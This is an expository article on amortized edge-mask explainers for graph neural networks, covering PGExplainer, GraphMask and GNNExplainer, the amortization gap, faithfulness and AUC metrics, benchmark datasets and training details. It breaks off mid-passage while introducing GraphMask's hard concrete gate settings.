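# Graph explainers trained once to generate edge masks: PGExplainer, GraphMask and their successors

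## Edge masks and the idea of training an explainer once

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining messages from the node's neighbours. Researchers use GNNs on data such as molecules, social networks and citation records. A GNN returns a prediction without a reason for it. A post-hoc explainer explains a trained model without changing its weights. For GNNs, its output is often an edge mask, which assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that edge's message to keep.

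A per-instance explainer obtains an edge mask by running a new optimization for each prediction. An amortized explainer is a second, small network that is trained once on many graphs and then produces masks for new ones without further optimization. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the amortized explainer PGExplainer, which scores every edge with one network. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduced another, GraphMask, which drops messages layer by layer.

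### Message passing and masks

Nitrobenzene, for example, has a ring of six carbon atoms. Five carry a hydrogen atom each, and the sixth carries a nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. In the molecule's graph, the atoms are the nodes and the 14 bonds are the edges. Each atom starts with a vector that records its element.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes a GNN layer as three steps. In the message step, a function computes a vector for each bond from the vectors of the atoms at its two ends. The nitrogen receives three messages, one from each oxygen and one from the ring carbon. In the aggregate step, the layer combines these messages into a single vector, for instance by adding them. In the update step, another function computes the nitrogen's new vector from the combined vector and its previous one. The layer applies these steps to all atoms at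 the same time.

After one layer, the nitrogen's vector contains information about the oxygens, but the vector of the ring carbon next to it doesn't until the second layer. In general, a node's vector after L layers depends only on nodes within L edges of it, and this neighbourhood is the node's computation graph. To classify a whole molecule, the GNN also needs a function that turns all the atom vectors into one vector for the graph. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) calls this function the readout. A last layer converts this vector into a probability, say 0.95, that the compound is mutagenic (causes mutations in DNA).

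An edge mask acts between the first step and the second. Suppose one oxygen sends the nitrogen the message (2, −1), and the other two messages add up to (1, 1), for a total of (3, 0). A mask value of 0.3 on that N–O bond scales the message to (0.6, −0.3), so the total becomes (1.6, 0.7). A value of 1 would leave the message unchanged, and a value of 0 would delete it. Because later layers are nonlinear, cutting a message to 30% may change the output a great deal or hardly at all, so a value of 0.3 does not mean that the bond accounts for 30% of the prediction.

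In software, the mask M usually multiplies the adjacency matrix A, which holds a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* writes this as A′ = A ⊙ M, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a GNN that sums its messages, this is the same as scaling each message.

### GNNExplainer: one optimization per prediction

GNNExplainer is the per-instance method with which PGExplainer and GraphMask compete. It starts from an ideal: find the small subgraph S that has the highest mutual information with the GNN's prediction Y,

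MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The GNN is fixed, so H(Y) is a constant, and the task reduces to finding a subgraph on which the GNN's output is as certain as possible. Trying every subgraph is out of the question for most inputs. Nitrobenzene's 14 bonds already give 16,384 subsets, and a molecule with 31 bonds gives about two billion.

Ying and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice with a fraction. Each edge gets one free parameter, a sigmoid function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and gradient descent adjusts all the parameters to minimise

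−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M)) + λ × (sum of the mask).

Here M is the table of free parameters and y is the class that the GNN predicted on the full graph. The first term rises when the GNN no longer predicts that class from the masked graph, and the second penalises every edge kept. A further entropy term pushes the values towards 0 or 1, and a final threshold removes the weak edges. GNNExplainer can also mask node features. Replacing subgraphs with fractional edge values relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but say the procedure finds good masks in practice.

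Each explanation takes 100 to 300 rounds of this optimization, and the next molecule starts over with fresh parameters. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, says that these reruns take too much computation to be feasible on pharmaceutical knowledge graphs and that the threshold is arbitrary.

### Amortization and the amortization gap

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many problems. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the general form. Each problem in a family asks for the y that minimises f(y; x) in some context x. The designer trains a model to predict the solution directly from x instead of solving each problem separately. For a graph explainer, x is the input graph together with the vectors the GNN computed on it, y is the mask, and f is a loss of the kind GNNExplainer minimises.

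Such a model can train on solutions that a slow solver has already found, or by lowering the average of f over many contexts. PGExplainer and GraphMask both do the latter, so they don't require running a per-instance explainer first. Both are also fully amortized, in Amos's terms, because the trained network maps a new graph to a mask without using the objective. A semi-amortized model would still use the objective at that stage, for instance to take a few gradient steps on the new graph.

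The word "amortized" came into machine learning through variational inference. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, a model in which hidden variables generate each data point, such as an image. Training it requires estimating, for every image, which hidden values could have produced it. Iterative methods repeat that estimation for each image. Kingma and Welling instead trained a "recognition model", a network that takes any image and outputs the estimate in a single pass. Amos reports that this approach takes 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 handwritten digits, compared with 8 seconds to solve the same problems from scratch to the same quality.

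Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, applied the idea to explanation with L2X, which picks the k features of each input that are most informative about a model's output. A selector network scores the features and is trained on a whole dataset to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the output. Explaining a new input then takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP, two older methods that probe the model around each input, need thousands of model evaluations. Chen and colleagues describe L2X as globally learning a local explainer, because all inputs share the selector but each gets its own explanation.

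*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X trains a surrogate model alongside its feature selector and scores the selected features with that surrogate rather than the original model. PGExplainer and GraphMask instead run the masked graph through the GNN being explained. This difference matters for faithfulness, because using the GNN itself ties the mask more closely to it. However, the masked graphs may be unlike any in the GNN's training data.

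*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) named the loss from sharing a network the amortization gap. This is the difference between the score of the shared network's answer for a data point and the score of the best answer for that point. The paper distinguishes it from the approximation gap, which is the loss from restricting the form of the answer. With a simple Gaussian form, the amortization gap accounted for 1.34 of the 2.77 nats (units of log-likelihood) lost on handwritten digits, and for 37.47 of the 52.22 lost on a harder set of colour photographs. A larger encoder narrowed the amortization gap on pictures of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats.

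Suppose two graphs each contain one edge whose mask value m is in question, and the two edges have identical endpoint vectors. The shared network gets the same input for both edges, so it must return the same m. Let the loss be 0.10 + (m − 0.9)² on the first graph and 0.20 + (m − 0.3)² on the second. A per-instance explainer can choose 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second, with losses of 0.10 and 0.20. The shared network minimizes the average loss at m = 0.6, where the losses are 0.19 and 0.29, so the amortization gap is 0.09 on each graph.

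The gap compares the shared network with the best possible mask. GNNExplainer may not find that mask in 300 rounds, so an amortized explainer can have a gap and still achieve a lower loss than GNNExplainer. The gap also measures only a difference in loss, so if the loss rewards the wrong thing, a mask that scores worse may describe the GNN better. Similarly, for autoencoders, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that limiting the shared network's capacity can be an advantage because it keeps the model from overfitting its training data.

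### Four properties and how to measure them

Papers on graph explainers often call a mask "better" without specifying how. The word can refer to at least four properties, and a method can have any one of them without the others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, whether or not it looks right to a person. Motif recovery is how well a mask picks out the substructure known to determine the label, either because someone planted it in the graph or because chemists have identified it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, make nearly the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and they class comparison with a human-defined answer under plausibility. Suppose a GNN bases its predictions on some other feature that tends to accompany nitro groups. A mask that highlights the nitro group then has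 perfect motif recovery but is unfaithful.

Consistency is how closely masks agree when the procedure is repeated, for instance with a different random seed. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, another review, notes that retraining GNNExplainer's mask may give different results for the same instance. A consistent explainer can still be wrong, since it could return the same wrong mask every time. Speed is the time an explanation takes, which depends heavily on whether training the shared network is included.

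The usual score for motif recovery is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Edges inside the motif count as positives, edges outside it count as negatives, and the mask values are the scores. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two motif edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other edges score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The motif edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a mask that gives every motif edge 0.51 and every other edge 0.49 gets a perfect AUC, even though it would filter messages on both groups of edges almost equally.

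Fidelity is the common measure of faithfulness, and it does not require a motif. It is the change in the prediction after removing the edges that the mask selects, or after keeping only those edges. Suppose the GNN gives nitrobenzene a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. If removing the selected edges lowers the probability to 0.30, fidelity under removal is 0.65, and a high value is good. If keeping only the selected edges gives 0.90, the change is 0.05, and a low value is good. Li and colleagues also define the removal version with probabilities, but their "inverse fidelity", which keeps only the selected edges, compares accuracy over a test set.

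Both versions depend on how many edges the mask selects, so authors report them together with sparsity, the share of edges left out. Selecting two of nitrobenzene's 14 bonds gives a sparsity of 0.86. Li and colleagues object that equal sparsity does not make the test equal for every node, because dropping half the edges may have no effect on a node with many neighbours but ruin the prediction for a node with few. Redundancy is another difficulty, because removing one of a molecule's two nitro groups may not change the prediction, and fidelity would then be near zero for edges that the GNN does use.

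### The test data

Most of the evidence on PGExplainer and competing methods comes from a handful of datasets. Ying and colleagues built the first four below by attaching small motifs to a larger base graph, and Luo and colleagues added BA-2motifs. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a type of random graph in which a few nodes have many of the edges.

| Dataset | What the GNN classifies | Base | Motif | Size |
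|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | nodes, 4 classes | BA graph of 300 nodes | 80 five-node "houses" | 1 graph, 700 nodes |
| BA-Community | nodes, 8 classes | two BA-Shapes graphs | houses | 1 graph, 1,400 nodes |
| Tree-Cycles | nodes, 2 classes | binary tree | six-node cycles | 1 graph, 871 nodes |
| Tree-Grid | nodes, 2 classes | binary tree | 3-by-3 grids | 1 graph, 1,231 nodes |
| BA-2motifs | graphs, 2 classes | BA graphs | a house or a five-node cycle | 1,000 graphs |
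| Mutagenicity ("MUTAG") | molecules, 2 classes | carbon rings and the rest | NH₂ and NO₂ groups | 4,337 molecules |

BA-Shapes has four node classes (the top, middle or bottom of a house motif, or outside one), and some random extra edges add noise. BA-Community has twice as many classes because they also depend on which of two communities a node belongs to, and its nodes have features that help identify the community. In the two tree datasets, the label indicates only whether a node is part of a motif. For BA-2motifs, Luo and colleagues report 800 graphs in their text but 1,000 in their table of statistics.

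The molecules are the only real data in the table, and their "correct" explanation is the least certain. Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless compounds, so they treated the rings as background and the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as the motifs. They scored only the mutagenic molecules, since the others have no explicit motif. Their GNN classified 87% of the test molecules correctly, but every AUC on this dataset rests on the assumption that it used those two groups to do so. Tortorella (2025) argues more broadly that simplistic synthetic graphs and a few expert-curated tasks are too narrow a basis for rigorous evaluation.

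The name MUTAG also refers to two different datasets, and scores on them are not comparable. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues use it for the 4,337 molecules, which other authors call Mutagenicity. *MAGE* (2024) uses both names for these molecules, one in its text and the other in its table. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) describes the older MUTAG, which contains 188 molecules, all aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compounds. Since every molecule in the older set has a nitro group, the presence of one cannot separate the two classes, and a test that rewards a mask for finding it would make little sense there.

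### What is in dispute

A trained network can produce a mask faster than a new optimization can, but whether its masks are also better is disputed. Luo and colleagues argue that an explainer trained on many instances gains a global view of the GNN, while GNNExplainer can only produce suboptimal explanations because it treats each instance separately. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue more specifically that per-instance optimization suffers from hindsight bias, meaning that it drops edges the model did use, because fewer edges would have given the same output. They argue that sharing one explainer across instances makes the masks more faithful.

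However, sharing one network across graphs may make the explanations worse because of the amortization gap. A network that explains thousands of graphs may return a mask that suits most of them but misses the edges behind an unusual prediction. It is therefore an open question whether sharing a network improves the explanations or only reduces the computation needed to produce them.

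## PGExplainer: one network that scores every edge

PGExplainer gets what Luo and colleagues call its "global view" from patterns that recur across predictions. Suppose a GNN classifies 1,000 molecules as mutagenic because of their nitro groups. GNNExplainer has to find the nitro group separately in each molecule, whereas a network trained on all 1,000 can learn the pattern they share. Luo and colleagues credit this for PGExplainer's better motif recovery, reporting relative AUC gains of up to 24.7% over the best competing method.

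Luo and colleagues give the example of a mutagenic molecule with two nitro groups. GNNExplainer's ten highest-ranked edges include the carbon rings and only part of a nitro group, while PGExplainer's include both groups. A reviewer of their paper suggested that a fragment of the motif may be enough to preserve the prediction for one molecule, so a per-instance explainer can stop there, whereas a shared network may fill in the missing pieces. The extra edges improve motif recovery, but they improve faithfulness only if the GNN used them for that molecule.

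### From subgraphs to edge probabilities

PGExplainer starts from GNNExplainer's mutual-information objective, which is equivalent to finding the subgraph S that minimizes the conditional entropy H(Y | G = S). A graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs, so Luo and colleagues look for a probability distribution over subgraphs instead of a single best one.

They assume that this distribution is a Gilbert random graph, in which each edge is present or absent independently of all the others. Let e_ij be 1 if the subgraph contains the edge between nodes i and j, which happens with probability θ_ij, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a whole subgraph is then a product over edges:

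P(S) = ∏ P(e_ij).

Nitrobenzene has 14 bonds, so specifying an arbitrary distribution over its subgraphs takes 16,383 numbers. If each bond is included independently, it takes only 14, one probability per bond. The problem is now to find the probabilities that minimise the average of H(Y | G = S) over random subgraphs.

Treating edges as independent rules out some natural explanations. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the GNN's prediction, and treat each group as one edge for simplicity. A good small explanation keeps exactly one group, and either will do. Independent coin flips cannot guarantee this unless they always keep one particular group and never the other. With a probability of 0.5 for each group, they keep exactly one half of the time, both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. Another reviewer of Luo and colleagues' paper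 called the independence assumption "strong" and asked whether it suits molecules better or worse than social networks, where a few nodes have most of the edges. The reviewer later noted that the reply did not address this question.

GNNExplainer also assumes that edges are independent, but it runs the GNN on the average graph, where each edge's weight is its probability. Ying and colleagues' justification for this step requires convexity, which neural networks lack. PGExplainer instead samples several graphs, runs the GNN on each and averages the results, so it does not need convexity.

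### A coin flip with a gradient

Sampling creates a problem for gradient descent. A small change in θ_ij usually leaves the outcome of a coin flip as it was, and occasionally switches it from 0 to 1, so there is no useful gradient to follow. PGExplainer replaces the coin flip with the binary concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in that returns a fraction. Each edge has a score ω_ij, which can be any real number, and its weight in a sampled graph is

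ê_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, ε is random noise between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. All the randomness is in ε, so for a given ε the weight changes smoothly with the score. As τ approaches 0, the weight approaches either 0 or 1, as in a coin flip where the probability of 1 is θ_ij = σ(ω_ij).

Take an edge with a score of 2, whose limiting probability is 0.88. If the noise is 0.5, the two logarithms cancel. The weight is then σ(2/5) = 0.60 at temperature 5 and σ(2/2) = 0.73 at temperature 2. Other noise values give:

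| Noise ε | Weight at τ = 5 | Weight at τ = 2 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

This edge has an 88% chance of getting a weight above 0.5 at any temperature. The temperature only affects how far the weight is from 0.5.

A low temperature gives nearly discrete graphs but makes training harder. The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is ê(1 − ê)/τ. With noise of 0.5, this is about 0.05 at temperature 5 and 0.10 at temperature 2, but only 0.00000002 at temperature 0.1, where the weight has saturated and the score can hardly change. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, relatively high temperatures work well in practice, and the temperature falls from 5 to 2 during training:

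τ(t) = 5 × (2/5)^t.

The document does not define t, but the formula fits the stated endpoints if t is the fraction of training completed. If t counted epochs (passes through the training data), the temperature would reach 2 after the first epoch and be practically 0 by the end. DGL, a software library for GNNs, has its own version of PGExplainer, and its example code computes t as the fraction of training completed, although it ends at a temperature of 1.

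The published temperature schedule stops at 2, so the GNN receives fractional edge weights throughout the explainer's training. For an edge with a score of 2, only about 2% of the weights sampled at that temperature exceed 0.95. The score would have to be about 5.9 for half of them to do so. The argument that the relaxation matches a coin flip depends on the temperature approaching zero, and training stays far from that limit. The GNN was also trained on graphs in which every edge had full weight.

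### One loss for many graphs

Luo and colleagues also replace the conditional entropy with a cross-entropy. The entropy is low whenever the GNN is certain about the masked graph, even if it is certain of a different class. The cross-entropy compares the GNN's prediction on the masked graph with its prediction on the original one. For a collection of graphs G₁, G₂ and so on, with K sampled versions of each, the loss is

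L = − Σ_i Σ_k Σ_c P(c | G_i) log P(c | Ĝ_i,k),

where i runs over graphs, k over samples and c over classes, and Ĝ_i,k is the k-th sampled version of graph i. Both probabilities come from the GNN being explained, whose weights stay fixed.

Suppose again that the GNN gives nitrobenzene a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. PGExplainer's loss is lowest, at 0.199, when the GNN also gives the sampled graph a probability of 0.95. The loss rises to 0.215 at 0.90 and to 0.240 at 0.99, so it is lowest for masks that reproduce the GNN's original confidence. GNNExplainer's loss uses only the predicted class, so it keeps falling as the mask increases that confidence, from 0.051 at 0.95 to 0.010 at 0.99. DGL's version of PGExplainer also uses only the predicted class, so it does not differ from GNNExplainer in this way.

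### The scoring network

With a free score for each edge, this procedure would still be a per-instance explainer. PGExplainer amortizes it by computing the scores with a shared network. The GNN first processes the full graph and produces a vector z for every node, called its embedding. For graph classification, the score of an edge depends on the embeddings of its two endpoints:

ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j]).

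The brackets join the vectors end to end, and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers. For node classification, the network has a third input, the embedding of the node v whose prediction needs explaining:

ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j; z_v]).

The third input, z_v, is necessary because the same edge can matter for one node and not for another. In BA-Shapes, all 700 nodes belong to one graph. An edge in the roof of a house may be essential for classifying the node at the top of that house but irrelevant for a nearby base node whose computation graph also contains it. Without z_v, the edge would have the same score for both predictions. A molecule has only one prediction to explain, so each edge needs only one score.

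After three GNN layers, a node's embedding reflects everything within three edges of that node, so the embeddings give the scoring network information about an edge's surroundings as well as its endpoints. The network has no other information about the graph, which limits the distinctions it can make.

An MLP's output also depends on the order of the endpoints, since [z_i; z_j] and [z_j; z_i] are different inputs. An undirected edge can therefore have a different score in each direction. DGL's code averages the two resulting weights.

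Luo and colleagues' GNNs produce embeddings of 20 numbers, so the MLP has 40 inputs for graph classification and 60 for node classification. It has one hidden layer of 64 units. For graph classification, the first layer has 40 × 64 weights and 64 bias terms, and the second has 64 weights and one bias term, for a total of 2,689 parameters. The node version has 3,969. (The *Supplementary Material* lists 20 inputs for the second layer, which must be a misprint, because the first layer has 64 outputs.)

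GNNExplainer learns one parameter per edge, so explaining a single molecule takes far fewer parameters than the 2,689 in PGExplainer's network. But the Mutagenicity data contain 266,894 edges, counting each bond in both directions, so explaining every molecule would take about 100 times as many parameters as PGExplainer has. PGExplainer's parameter count also stays the same as graphs grow. For a new graph, PGExplainer computes each edge's score once, whereas GNNExplainer goes through all the edges again in every round of optimization.

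### Training

The procedure for graph classification has two stages. In the first, the GNN processes each full graph once, which provides the embeddings and the original predictions. In the second, the explainer goes through the following steps in every epoch:

1. The MLP scores every edge of every graph.
2. For each graph, the binary concrete formula turns the scores into K sets of edge weights, each with new noise.
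3. The GNN makes a prediction for each weighted graph.
4. The loss compares these predictions with the original ones, and backpropagation carries its gradient through the GNN to the MLP, whose parameters change while the GNN's do not.

For node classification, each instance is a node. PGExplainer first extracts the node's computation graph, so it scores only the edges that can affect the prediction.

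Luo and colleagues use the same settings for all six datasets. Training lasts 30 epochs with a learning rate of 0.003, a weight of 0.05 on the size penalty and a weight of 1.0 on the entropy penalty. The pseudocode places the parameter update after the loop over graphs, which would mean only 30 updates. DGL's example updates after every batch of 64 graphs, for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. An example on PyTorch Geometric's documentation page, *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer*, uses the original 30 epochs and learning rate.

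After training, the noise is no longer needed. DGL applies the sigmoid directly to the score, with no temperature, so an edge with a score of 2 gets a mask value of 0.88. During training, the GNN would typically have received that edge with a weight between 0.60 and 0.73. This change does not affect the order of the edges, so the AUC stays the same, but the final mask differs from the ones the loss evaluated. To produce a subgraph as the explanation, Luo and colleagues keep the top-ranked edges, which moves the result even further from the graphs used in training.

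### Penalties on the mask

The cross-entropy alone does little to make the explainer drop edges, because keeping the whole graph reproduces the prediction exactly. Luo and colleagues describe four additional terms, including size and entropy terms from GNNExplainer.

The paper defines the size term as the sum of the absolute values of the scores ω_ij. Taken literally, this would pull every score towards 0, which gives each edge a probability of 0.5 rather than removing it. DGL's code instead penalises the sum of the edge weights, which pushes those weights towards 0.

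For a mask value m, the entropy term is −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m), which is 0.69 at m = 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99.

The budget term is an alternative to the size term for users who know how large an explanation they want. It equals the total edge weight minus a budget B, or 0 if the total is within the budget. With a budget of 5, a mask with a total weight of 8.2 has a penalty of 3.2, and one with a total weight of 4.6 has none.

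The connectivity term favours motifs that hang together. For two edges that share a node, with weights a and b, it equals

−[(1 − a) log(1 − b) + a log b].

The penalty is 0.33 if both weights are 0.9 or both are 0.1, and 2.08 if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. The term therefore favours including or excluding neighbouring edges together. This suits nitro groups and house motifs, but it would penalise a correct explanation made of scattered edges.

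The main results in the published paper use only the size and entropy terms, because Luo and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with GNNExplainer. The connectivity term therefore can't explain why PGExplainer's explanations look contiguous in those experiments, although one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers attributed the contiguity to it.

The *Supplementary Material* reports that the AUC on BA-Shapes stays between 0.96 and 0.97 as the weights of the size and entropy terms vary between 0 and 5. Without either term, PGExplainer remains competitive on all the synthetic datasets except BA-Community, where the entropy term is important. It is somewhat surprising that motif recovery on most of these graphs does not depend on the penalties, since keeping every edge would satisfy the cross-entropy. This may be because AUC measures only the order of the scores.

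Luo and colleagues tested the connectivity term on a much smaller scale, explaining a single instance from BA-Shapes after adding one random edge for every five nodes. Without the term, PGExplainer selected several disconnected edges, all inside motifs. With it, the selected edges tended to form one connected piece.

### Are the explanations global?

When Luo and colleagues submitted the PGExplainer paper to NeurIPS, the main disagreement was over their claim that the method gives a global view. One reviewer argued that PGExplainer is still a local explainer, because each mask applies to a single node or graph. The shared network would be a global explanation only if people could interpret it, and a network with 2,689 parameters is hardly simple enough for that. The reviewer also pointed to a figure that presents the nitro group as the explanation for mutagenic molecules in general. PGExplainer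 does not output that conclusion. Someone has to compare many masks to find what they share, and Luo and colleagues had criticised GNNExplainer for needing this kind of additional analysis.

Two other reviewers objected that GNNExplainer can also explain several instances. Ying and colleagues describe a procedure that selects a reference node whose embedding is close to the average for its class, aligns the other nodes' explanations with the reference node's, and combines them into a prototype, for instance by taking the median for each edge. Unlike a single PGExplainer mask, the prototype is a global explanation of the class. Ying and colleagues acknowledge, however, that alignment is hard when neighbourhoods are noisy or varied, and that the closely related problem of finding the largest subgraph common to several graphs is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently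 in general.

In their reply, Luo and colleagues agreed that PGExplainer explains each instance individually, and said that it differs from GNNExplainer in sharing parameters across instances. They kept the word "global", citing this sharing. Their stronger argument, in the *Supplementary Material*, is that GNNExplainer selects the reference node and aligns the graphs in separate steps that are not optimised jointly with the explanation, so errors in those steps may make the result worse. This is a reasonable case for training on many instances at once, but it does not make the resulting masks global. One reviewer also observed that the paper never tests whether looking at the masks gives people a better general understanding of the GNN.

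In their final summary, the reviewers asked Luo and colleagues to avoid the label "global explanations". The published conference paper describes model-level explanations "for each instance with a global view", which is closer to what the method does. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version published four years later, uses the label again, stating that the shared parameters make PGExplainer suitable for providing "global explanations of GNNs".

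### The 2024 journal version

The journal version keeps the same objective, scoring network and headline gain of 24.7%. It changes only the connectivity term in the formulas above, which now compares the limiting probabilities σ(ω_ij) of neighbouring edges instead of their sampled weights, so the penalty no longer depends on the noise or the temperature. Luo and colleagues also measure the average number of separate pieces in an explanation on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. In the case they highlight, it fell from 1.62 to 1.50. They count this as a 20% improvement because the ideal is one piece, but many explanations evidently remained in more than one piece.

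The first of two new experiments on the design restricts the noise ε to the range from s to 1 − s. With s = 0 the noise has its full range, as in the original method, and with s = 0.5 it is always 0.5, which removes the randomness. On the mutagenicity data, random sampling consistently recovered motifs better than the deterministic version. On Tree-Cycles, Luo and colleagues report an advantage for s between 0.1 and 0.3, which excludes the original setting. Sampling therefore seems to help, but the full range of noise is not always best.

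The second experiment replaces the two-layer MLP with a linear function, a three-layer MLP or a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN. None of the more complex options improved the results. Luo and colleagues explain that the embeddings already combine node features with graph structure, so a simple function can extract the relevant edges. The result also suggests that a larger scoring network would do little to close an amortization gap on these datasets, at least one that motif recovery can detect.

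The journal version also tests whether PGExplainer's advantage depends on the GNN. The original experiments used the architecture from the GNNExplainer paper. When a GCN replaced it, both explainers recovered motifs less well, but PGExplainer remained ahead on five of the six datasets, all but Tree-Grid.

Luo and colleagues also tested fidelity by removing edges from BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid in the order of their mask values and tracking the GNN's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with PGExplainer's ranking than with GNNExplainer's. This is more direct evidence of fidelity than an AUC, because it depends on the GNN's behaviour. However, the motifs determine the labels in both datasets, so a ranking that puts motif edges first is likely to do well on either measure. The test would be more informative on data where the GNN might rely on something other than the motifs.

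The largest addition is a method for training the explainer and the GNN together. The GNN first learns the task on its own. Both networks then train on the sum of two losses, one for predicting the true label from the full graph and one for predicting it from sampled subgraphs. The aim is to make the GNN ignore noisy edges. On five datasets of proteins, small molecules and cuneiform signs, the combined system classified graphs more accurately than a plain GCN, by up to 17.8%. On the explanation benchmarks, its AUC was comparable to or better than ordinary PGExplainer's. This version is no longer a post-hoc explainer, since it changes the GNN's weights. Its masks describe a GNN that has learned to work with masked graphs, so they cannot explain what an existing GNN computes.

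Luo and colleagues apply PGExplainer to brain scans of 460 people. Each person's graph has 76 brain regions as nodes, and its edges represent functional connections between them. A GNN predicts which of two groups a person belongs to, based on a score that links brain data to 151 behavioural measures. The researchers average the regions' importance weights over all 460 people and compare the resulting pattern with one from a traditional statistical analysis. The rank correlation is statistically significant but modest (0.33, p = 0.003).

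This application also bears on the dispute about global explanations, because the group pattern comes from averaging individual masks after PGExplainer has produced them. Averaging is easy here because every brain graph has the same 76 regions. Atoms in different molecules don't correspond in this way, so a general statement about mutagenic molecules would still require some way to match the parts that different masks select.

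## GraphMask: dropping messages layer by layer

PGExplainer gives each edge one value, which scales that edge's message in every layer of the GNN. GraphMask keeps or drops each edge's message separately in each layer. In nitrobenzene, it could keep the message from an oxygen to the nitrogen in the first layer and the message from the nitrogen to the ring in the second, and drop all the others. The mask would then trace a path from the oxygen to the ring. Schlichtkrull and colleagues wanted such paths because they were studying GNNs that process language, where a path through a sentence or set of documents is a natural way to show what the GNN did.

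The GraphMask paper argues that sharing one explainer network across examples makes explanations more faithful, because an explainer trained separately for each example can exploit the finished prediction, which the GNN did not have while it was computing its messages.

### A gate and a baseline

For the message m that node u sends to node v in a given layer, GraphMask computes a gate z and passes on

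m̃ = z × m + (1 − z) × b.

A gate of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it with b, a baseline vector that GraphMask learns for each layer. Every edge in a layer has the same baseline, so it contains no information about the sender.

Replacing the message with zeros would be simpler, but GNNs can be sensitive to how many messages a node receives. Suppose a node usually receives ten messages that add up to about (20, 10). If an explainer sets seven of them to zero, the total falls to about (6, 3), which may be far smaller than any total in the training data. The GNN's output could then change even if the seven messages were irrelevant. Replacing them with a baseline of (2, 1) keeps the total near (20, 10). In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about DiffMask, a related method that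 masks words instead of edges. They point out that multiplying by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information.

GraphMask replaces a dropped message with the baseline, so the GNN still receives something along that edge and can register that the edge exists. A closed gate therefore shows that the message's content was superfluous, but not that the edge could have been absent. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) notes that GraphMask masks messages rather than edges, and that an explainer alters the model in one way before an evaluator alters it in another. A test that deletes edges may thus evaluate GraphMask's masks under a different alteration from the one used in training.

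The gate depends on three vectors: those of the two nodes in the layer below, and the message itself. A network with one hidden layer turns them into a score. Each layer of the GNN has its own gate network, which all edges and all graphs share. (Some GNNs compute all their messages at once by matrix multiplication, and for these GraphMask uses a cheaper gate that depends only on the two node vectors and the type of edge.)

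To explain a prediction, GraphMask first runs the GNN on the full graph to get these vectors and computes all the gates from them. It then runs the GNN again with the gates applied. The gated messages in the first layer produce new node vectors, the second layer computes its messages from those, and so on up to the prediction.

### Gates that close completely

PGExplainer's binary concrete weights can come close to 0 but never reach it. A message multiplied by 0.05 still contains all its information, and a later layer could scale it up again. Schlichtkrull and colleagues want to guarantee that nothing gets through a closed gate, so they use the hard concrete distribution. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) devised it in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* to remove unnecessary weights from neural networks during training.

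A hard concrete sample starts as a binary concrete sample s, which depends on the score ω, the noise ε and the temperature τ by the same formula as in PGExplainer. The next step stretches s from the range between 0 and 1 to a wider range between l and r, where l is below 0 and r is above 1. The last step clips anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1:

z = min(1, max(0, s × (r − l) + l)).

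Louizos and colleagues give this version. The appendix to the GraphMask paper has the limits swapped, as s × (l − r) + r, which would reverse the gates. With limits of −0.2 and 1.2, a sample of s = 0.9 should stretch to 1.06 and give a fully open gate, but the printed formula gives −0.06 and a closed one. According to the same appendix, a positive score opens the gates, so the formula must be a misprint.

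Schlichtkrull and colleagues use a temperature of 1/3. The limits of −0.2 and 1.2 appear in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, which also has them in the right order. For an edge with a score of 0, these settings give:

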